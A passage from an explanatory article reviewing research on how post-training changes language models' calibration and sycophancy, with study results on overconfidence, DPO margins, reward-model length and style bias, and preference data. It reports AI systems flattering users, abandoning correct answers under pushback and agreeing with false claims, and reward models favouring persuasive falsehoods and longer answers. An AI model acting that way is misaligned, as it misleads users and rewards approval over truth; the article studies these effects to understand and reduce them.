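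Meta applied the same principle to Llama 3 in 2024. The company generated questions from pretraining text, compared the model's sampled answers with that text, and trained the model to decline to answer questions it consistently got wrong. Meta wanted post-training to match the model's answers to its knowledge from pretraining rather than add new knowledge.

### When a warmer style produces more errors

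Changing a model's style can also affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, on answers rewritten in a warmer tone but meant to keep the same content.

The models tuned for a warmer tone made more mistakes on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from about 5 points on trivia to nearly 9 on medical questions. When the user also stated a false belief, the increase was about 11 points. Tuning for a colder tone with the same method didn't produce a similar rise, so the warmth caused the extra errors rather than the additional training.

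Most of the models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. This suggests that they still had the facts but expressed them less reliably in conversation. Warm speakers in the training text may be less likely to correct people, and a model that learns to write like them may also learn to go along with mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't trace the effect to particular training documents, so this explanation is a conjecture.

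### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence about confidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), based on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and checked how often the options in each group were right. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 after post-training. The plots cover a single model and don't show which part of post-training caused the change.

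Several groups made similar comparisons on open models in 2026. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the average calibration error from 0.062 to 0.193. The error rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B.

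Multiple-choice questions always include the right answer among the options. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked for short written answers to 22,267 trivia questions. They tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and counted the errors each model made with at least 95% confidence. The third column shows the share of confident answers that were right, calculated from their counts.

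| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Confident answers that were right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of this increase reflects higher confidence overall, because confident right answers also became more common. But at least 95% of a well-calibrated model's confident answers should be right. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

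The main results also show accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points after tuning. But an appendix that splits the questions by source shows accuracy rising for every model family it lists. For example, Mistral 7B's accuracy on one of the two question sets rises from 28.5% to 38.2%. Because of this conflict, the paper is weak evidence that tuning makes models less accurate. The finding about confidence is more secure, because confident errors and calibration error rise in both the main results and the appendix. Two annotators also checked 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that nearly 99% were real mistakes.

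Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, concluded instead that instruction tuning does not consistently worsen calibration. They tested 41 models, including eight pairs that could be compared before and after tuning. Calibration was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three, including Qwen2.5 7B, where the error fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

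### Why the results differ

The task explains part of the disagreement. Ganesh and colleagues measured calibration on 500 voice commands, such as "Set an alarm for 7am". The model had to sort each command into one of 60 categories by writing the category's name, which tests whether it can use a list of labels, not whether it can recall facts. A base model may understand a command but spread its probability over several ways of writing the label, so the label it produces gets a low probability even when it is right. Tuning teaches the model to follow the required format, which can correct this underconfidence.

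The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this explanation. The base model labelled 68.8% of the commands correctly. Overconfidence alone could have produced a calibration error of at most 0.312, and only if the model had been completely certain of every answer. The actual error was 0.396, so the model must have been underconfident about some answers. After tuning, the error fell to 0.329.

Kalai and colleagues imagined a model that is well calibrated but nearly always wrong, and Ganesh and colleagues found a real one. Pythia 1.4B had the lowest calibration error in their study, 0.032, but labelled only 3% of the commands correctly.

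The effect of instruction tuning on calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured confidence in the same answers in two ways, using three pairs of models on three multiple-choice tests. When they used the models' computed probabilities, tuning made calibration worse in all nine comparisons. When they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, tuning made calibration better in six.

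For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.2% of a set of school science questions correctly both before and after tuning. Its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, which is closer to its accuracy, so its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.085. This improvement came mainly from the overall rise in confidence and doesn't show that the model became better at recognising its mistakes.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for stated confidence but found worse calibration after tuning. They asked about all four options to each question in turn, while Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and that tuning raises the confidence it states from 50% to 90%, whichever option it is asked about:

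| Options that researchers ask about | Share that are right | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen one | 80% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All four | 25% | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The same change in the model counts as a large improvement on one measure and a severe deterioration on the other.

Huang and colleagues used another measure, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a name's three tokens have probabilities of 0.87, 1 and 1, the probability of the whole name is 87%, but the geometric mean is about 95%. Some of their "95% confident" answers were therefore considerably less probable as a whole. The effect grows with the length of the answer, so it is risky to compare models that write short answers with models that write full sentences.

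The remaining difference between base and chat models is that chat models normally receive text in a template that marks which turns are the user's and which are the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the tuned models with and without this template. Using it raised the average calibration error from 0.193 to 0.220, which is about a sixth of the total increase, and the changed weights caused the rest.

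The template had a much larger effect on written answers. The table shows the confident errors Huang and colleagues counted in a separate test.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the weights account for most of the increase. Measured by the number of errors, that is true only of Mistral 7B, and only barely. In the other two models, most of the additional errors appeared only with the template. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the weights, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the tuned models' plain prompt lacked. The template may matter less in a multiple-choice exam because a conversational style can have little effect on a single-letter answer.

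The studies agree fairly well about questions of fact. The probabilities that tuned models compute are less well calibrated than those of their base versions, usually because the tuned models are overconfident. Tuning can move the confidence that a model states in words closer to its accuracy or further away.

### Which stage raises confidence

Released chat models have been through several training stages, so these comparisons can't show which stage is responsible. The Allen Institute for AI has published the intermediate versions of two earlier model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2. Both went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Huang and colleagues counted confident errors at each stage of Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B.

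Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested Olmo 2 differently. They asked it to choose between options at random with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. In this example, a model that always chose A would have a distance of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

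| After this stage | Tülu 3: confident errors | Tülu 3: confident answers that were right | Olmo 2: distance from requested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 96% | 0.24 |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 92% | 0.32 |
| DPO | 621 | 88% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 87% | 0.44 |

Every stage moved both models in the same direction. In Tülu 3, instruction tuning caused the largest proportional rise in confident errors, while DPO caused the largest absolute rise. The Olmo 2 results concern how varied a model's choices are, not factual accuracy, but they help explain the overconfidence because a model that concentrates its probability on one option will also do so when that option is wrong.

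Mistral 7B appears to contradict this pattern because instruction tuning changed how it phrased its answers. In a version called Zephyr, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. Instruction tuning had taught the model to answer in sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" lowered the average token probability. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold for a confident answer from 95% to 80%, the instruction-tuned version made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

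Jang and colleagues also checked whether any extra training would have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model with further pretraining, much of it on code. Its choices were about as varied as before, with a distance of 0.17 compared with 0.20, while the chat version of the same base model reached 0.54. In another test, they added varying amounts of the change that instruction tuning had made to Olmo 2's weights. The distance grew as they added more, and kept growing when they exaggerated the change by a quarter. The narrowing therefore comes from training on instructions, not from more training in general.

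Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which normally favours good calibration, so it is less obvious why it should raise confidence. One likely reason is that developers may train on a small set of examples several times, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Once a model has begun to memorise its examples, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain. The examples are also mostly direct answers in a uniform style, which may make the model spread less probability over alternatives.

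For DPO, Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the loss. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the starting model and multiplied by $\beta$. The push to widen the margin is proportional to

$$\sigma(-m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and about 0.05 when it is 3, but it never reaches 0. Separating the two answers further therefore always lowers the loss, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify the difference.

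To test this, they trained a Mistral 7B model on the same preferences with ordinary DPO and with a version that stops rewarding wider margins beyond a ceiling. The ceiling is lower when the starting model is less certain. After eight passes through the data, the model trained with ordinary DPO made 2,409 confident errors and was 43.8% accurate, while the model trained with the ceiling made 1,559 and was 47.6% accurate. Since the ceiling was the only difference, this is good evidence that unlimited margins contribute to overconfidence. But after a single pass, the ceiling prevented only 2% of the confident errors, so it would be of little help to developers who train briefly.

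Judges who prefer confident wording would add to the effect of the loss, but a model can become overconfident without them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't depend on what judges like, and it still increased Tülu 3's confident errors on trivia.

### Whether the base model's confidence can be recovered

Overconfidence is easier to correct if tuning has only exaggerated the differences between the scores a model gives its answers. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that they could largely restore a preference-trained model's calibration on multiple-choice questions by dividing its scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this would reduce a confidence of 95% to 76%. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can help a user spot errors only if the model still tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

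Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked inside the network for signals that survive tuning. They prompted base models to state high or low confidence about the same question and subtracted the average internal state for low confidence from the average for high confidence. They then added multiples of this difference to the tuned models' internal states. In Llama 3.1 8B, shifting the states one way lowered the average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 96%. The same method worked on Qwen and Mistral, so the internal direction that controls stated confidence at least partly survives tuning.

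The base version of Qwen2.5 7B had useful information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence largely didn't reflect. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. The first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. But the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the network, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relationship.

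Miao and Ungar combined the two. They used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each mathematics problem, then adjusted the model's internal state until it stated roughly that figure. The calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B. The probe supplies all the information about accuracy, and the adjustment only makes the model express it. The published results list these models under their base names, so they don't show that the whole method works after tuning.

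Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about accuracy, using probes trained to separate right answers from confident errors in Mistral 7B. A probe near the end of the network ranked a right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time in the base model and 80% of the time after ten passes of DPO, compared with 50% for guessing. So even heavy preference training left most of the signal in place.

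Ordinary users can't read a model's internal states, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a way to improve calibration by changing only the prompt. They showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, but it also lowered the models' confidence in right answers, not only wrong ones.

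Asking a model the same question several times is a less reliable way to check its answer after tuning. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer, and the explanations were more alike in the tuned models than in the base models in all nine comparisons. Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors from Mistral 7B, and about 68% of them persisted. Agreement among ten samples was hardly better than chance at separating the model's confident right answers from its confident errors. These were the hardest cases, however, because Huang and colleagues had already excluded every answer about which the model was openly unsure.

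Recognising an error also doesn't give a model the right answer. When Mistral 7B made a confident error on ordinary trivia, Huang and colleagues found that the right answer's first token was among the model's five most probable choices 46% of the time. On questions about more obscure subjects, this fell to 21%.

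## Do people prefer agreeable and confident answers to correct ones?

Whether preference learning replaces truth with approval depends on how strongly the people judging answers reward other qualities, such as agreement or a confident tone, and whether these sometimes outweigh correctness.

### What predicted people's choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) began by documenting sycophancy in five assistants of the time. When told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 changed its answer 86% of the time and GPT-4 32% of the time. Changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. These models are obsolete, but Queen and Zou found that one of the effects, praising a text more when the user likes it, has grown stronger in newer models.

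To find out whether people's judgements could be the cause, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the crowdworkers' choices with

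$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is that feature's weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features with the largest effects, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. But GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, so where it missed an error, the feature measured only how truthful an answer seemed.

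When a user is wrong, an answer can't both agree with them and be correct, so the result depends on the difference between the small weights on agreement and truthfulness. Suppose that agreement alone raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, or 0.24 in log-odds, and that truthfulness alone raises it to 55%, or 0.20. A wrong answer that agrees with the user then has an advantage of 0.04 and wins 51% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best solution for this reward has 1.5 times the starting model's odds of agreeing. If truthfulness raised the chance to 57% instead, training would divide those odds by 1.5. The truthfulness figures are invented, but a regression on imperfect labels can't reliably show which of two weights this close is larger.

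### Convincing falsehoods and plain corrections

Sharma and colleagues also compared agreement and truth directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and ranked them by the probability Claude 2 gave of each being true. One of the easiest was that sound can travel through a vacuum, and one of the hardest was that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each misconception, they prepared answers that corrected the user and one that argued persuasively for the misconception, which they chose from 4,096 attempts by its reward-model score.

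The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive falsehood to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This figure is weak evidence of how truth affected its preferences, because the falsehood was a full paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the falsehood 45% of the time.

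Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of a falsehood and an explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false belief, so they had no reason to feel flattered. They chose wrongly mostly because they could not tell which argument was true, as did the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. More time and access to sources could help judges with that problem, but would not help if they knew the correct answer and still preferred the other one.

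The reward model didn't fully use the information it had about truth. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model favoured less sycophantic answers. They also had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks supported the falsehood. Picking a truthful answer whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

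Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on users' texts became more biased towards their preferences, and it repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or instruction tuning must have contributed.

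### Confident wording and hidden errors

Judges can penalise only the errors they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects which errors judges notice. They instructed five chat models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

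| Tone requested | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the authoritative answers as the most accurate and the cautious ones as the least accurate, when the real order was the reverse. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing when they checked the answers themselves, which may have affected the numbers. But the gap for authoritative answers is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

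The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them answers to a different question. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less true, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them.

Another group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. In a regression on ratings from an earlier round, a refusal lowered the score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't show which caused the other. At the same quality rating, Cohere's Command model was less assertive than Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF. This is weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference, because the two models differed in many other ways and two of the three researchers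 worked at Cohere.

### When longer answers win

Length is easier to measure than tone. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers, Stack uses votes on a technical forum, and RLCD uses pairs of answers generated by a language model. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

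They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that measures only length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

This is highest when the answer has the target length $L$. The last two columns show how often simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Preferences | Tokens per answer, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with learned reward | Wins with length-only reward |
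|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that ignored the content of an answer did about as well as one learned from preferences. A bias towards length in the simulated judges may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length apparently improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by making them more detailed.

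The preference data only slightly favoured longer answers, but the reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length, at 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The bias had therefore grown before reinforcement learning started. This is probably because a network can detect length much more easily than correctness, so a reward model fitted to noisy choices relies on length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared. But the reward model had learned little besides length, as its accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

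### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Counting how often people prefer agreement can exaggerate their taste for flattery, because many users are right. To account for this, a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of the majority of three human annotators in 92% of 299 test examples.

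They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
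| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement is modest in the first two datasets and almost absent in the third. In HH-RLHF, it is similar in size to the effect of up to 6 points that Sharma and colleagues found. However, Sharma and colleagues held other features constant, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not.

Annotators for Community Alignment chose among four answers and picked the single most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. Most answers tied, which limits what this figure can show. If 21% of the comparisons had a single most agreeable answer, choosing at random would also give about 5.3%. The figure is evidence against a strong preference for agreement, but it doesn't show that annotators avoided agreeable answers.

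The results also depended on the kind of claim. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

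Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. The first row supports them, since people should prefer agreement with a valid claim. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment also show little or no preference for agreeing with invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena fits the simple explanation, however, because its voters favoured agreement with moral or relationship claims even more when the claims were invalid than when they were valid. These voters were real users judging answers to their own messages, so they had more reason than hired annotators to enjoy being told they were right.

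The paper proposes a narrower account of how preference data could cause sycophancy. A dataset with many valid claims rightly rewards agreement, and a model trained on it may learn to associate agreement with reward in general. Suppose that 80% of users' claims are valid, and that judges choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the claim is valid and 40% of the time when it isn't. (These shares are invented.) A reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones sees agreement win

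$$0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.4=0.64$$

of the time. It therefore gives agreement a bonus of $\ln(0.64/0.36)\approx 0.58$ for every claim, including the false ones where most judges wanted a correction. In this example, the model learns to flatter although its judges don't like flattery.

If this account is right, developers should count the valid and invalid claims in their data and rebalance them before training. Choosing more careful annotators would not be enough. The account is still a hypothesis, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the preferences but did not train a model on them. A reward model that can recognise some false claims would also learn to give a smaller bonus for agreeing with those claims.

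### Being told you were right

Sycophancy about facts differs from social affirmation, in which a chatbot tells users that they behaved well or were right in a quarrel. The chatbot's answer may contain no false statement, and there is usually no answer key, so researchers can compare it with what other people would say.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025; published in *Science* in March 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those advised by a sycophantic model rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about.

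The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may explain why users became less willing to make up.

This is stronger evidence that people like flattery than the test with misconceptions, because the participants acted as the user and the advice was about them. A developer who trained a model on their ratings would reward affirmation. OpenAI believed that thumbs-up ratings had helped to do this in the GPT-4o update, which it withdrew. But the experiments don't show that people prefer a false date or a wrong diagnosis to a correct one, and someone who enjoys hearing that they won an argument may still want accurate facts.

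Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite another study by Cheng's group, which found slightly more social affirmation in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four existing preference datasets. The differences were statistically significant.

### Whether reward models pick the correct answer

A reward model trained on these judgements has to apply them to answers that no person has seen. Researchers test this with pairs in which one answer is known to be right and the other wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results for three older reward models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. All three scored about 60% on the correctness section of a test called PPE, where guessing would give 50%, and 67% to 69% on another test, RM-Bench.

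RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour style over correctness. It contains right and wrong answers in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Some comparisons pair a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted wrong one. In these, even leading reward models of the time chose the correct answer only 46.6% of the time on average, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

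An average score can hide this weakness. In an invented example, a reward model picks the right answer 90% of the time when style favours it, 67% when both answers have the same style and 44% when style favours the wrong one. Its average is 67%, but a language model trained with it could still get more reward for a list of bullet points than for a correct fact.

These scores show that a reward model can be worse at judging correctness than the people whose preferences it was trained to predict. Crowdworkers who see a correct answer in plain text can check it by looking it up, while a reward model usually has only the text and what is stored in its parameters. The models tested are no longer the best available, so the scores don't show how well current ones resist being swayed by style.

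### Chatbot rankings and style

Rankings based on votes have the same problem. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena has offered a version of its ranking with "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes. In simplified form, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma\,z\big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ measures how much longer $A$'s answer is, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of length on votes. Headings, lists and bold text get similar terms. Suppose that model $A$ wins 60% of its votes against $B$, an advantage of 0.41 in log-odds, and that longer answers account for 0.30 of it. If their answers were equally long, the advantage would be 0.11, and $A$ would win about 53% of votes. When the site first applied the method, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude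 3.5 Sonnet rose.

A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the correction removes that advantage too. It also doesn't adjust for agreement with the user or for errors that voters fail to notice. It changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a model on the raw votes still trains it on biased data.

Despite these problems, models that users prefer also tend to be more accurate. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings of 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One ranking used benchmarks with known answers. The others used Arena's public votes or the scores that two reward models gave to open-ended answers. Arena had trained one on more than five million human preferences, and the other was Skywork, a public model. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order as the benchmarks, and 0 means no relationship.

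| Subject | Public votes | Arena's reward model | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Other knowledge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Skywork matched human preferences less closely than Arena's reward model did, and its rankings also matched the correctness benchmarks less closely. This counts against the idea that people's preferences generally conflict with correctness. The evidence is only suggestive because the comparison covers just two reward models. Several of the researchers also work at Arena.

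The correlations also can't show which answer people prefer when two answers to the same question differ in both style and accuracy. A capable model may win votes because it writes well and separately score highly on benchmarks because it knows more.

### How much training would have to amplify the bias

The preference for agreement in the data is small, so the approval view depends on training to enlarge it. In the earlier formula for the optimal model, a reward advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. To raise the rate of wrong agreement from 20% to 40%, the odds must rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of about 2.7. The required penalty weight is therefore

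$$\beta=\frac{\Delta r}{\ln 2.67}\approx\frac{\Delta r}{0.98}.$$

| Assumed bias | Reward advantage | Penalty weight that doubles wrong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More agreeable answer wins 59% of the time, as in HH-RLHF | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| It wins 52.5%, as in Community Alignment | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It wins 51%, as in the invented example above | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Singhal and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.04 for their standard runs and 0.12 for runs they wanted to keep closer to the starting model. In theory, then, even the smallest of these biases could double the rate of wrong agreement. But the figures in the first two rows are based on a preference measured over all claims, not just false ones. If the reward model recognises a false claim and rewards the correction, the advantage of agreeing shrinks or reverses. In practice, training also usually stops well before the optimum.

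Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured amplification directly, though with a language model as the judge instead of people. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Another model wrote grading instructions for each value. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, a second set rewarded the opposite of each value. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against each set for 1,000 steps of GRPO.

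Models trained to follow the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. The gap between the first two groups appeared for all 20 values and was still growing, from 1.7 points after 500 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. With 20 randomly picked values, the effect went in both directions. Training amplified the judge's bias slowly, even though some of the instructions openly rewarded agreement. A longer run or a larger model might have given a different result.

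Sycophancy can also increase without judges who prefer agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces the rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy after DPO to neutral preference data. Information about the user can also increase it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile matching the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of someone else had little effect.

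In the same test, the rate of inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across models. Adding a profile raised the rate by 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini but by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6. All the major developers post-train their chat models on preferences, so a general human liking for agreement can't explain a range this wide. Much of it must come from differences in how developers select their data, build their rewards and test for the problem.

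## Does rewarding correctness make models track it?

Developers who don't trust people's preferences to reward accuracy can train models to be correct more directly. They can rank pairs of answers by factual accuracy, reward only correct answers, or also reward admissions of doubt. All of these methods change how a model answers, at least on questions like those it was trained on. It is harder to extend the improvement to other questions, or to be sure that the grader has measured correctness at all.

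### Ranking answers by factuality

An early approach kept the DPO loss and changed only the rule for picking the preferred answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several biographies of the same person from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and split each into claims. In each pair of biographies, they preferred the one with the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia. Another version used the model's own confidence in the claims instead of a reference text. Models trained on these pairs had factual error rates up to 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than Meta's chat version of the model.

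*FLAME* (2024) applied the idea to general requests, with one reward for factuality and another for following instructions. The separation matters because a model can avoid false claims by saying very little.

Chaduvula and colleagues, who found that ordinary DPO increased factual errors in five of seven models, proposed a simpler remedy called F-DPO. It needs only a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer and works in four steps:

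1. Take a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and have GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or not.
2. Have a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors, to create more pairs in which only one answer is factual.
3. Swap the two answers wherever the preferred one is false and the rejected one is factual.
4. Train with the DPO loss, but demand a wider margin on pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual.

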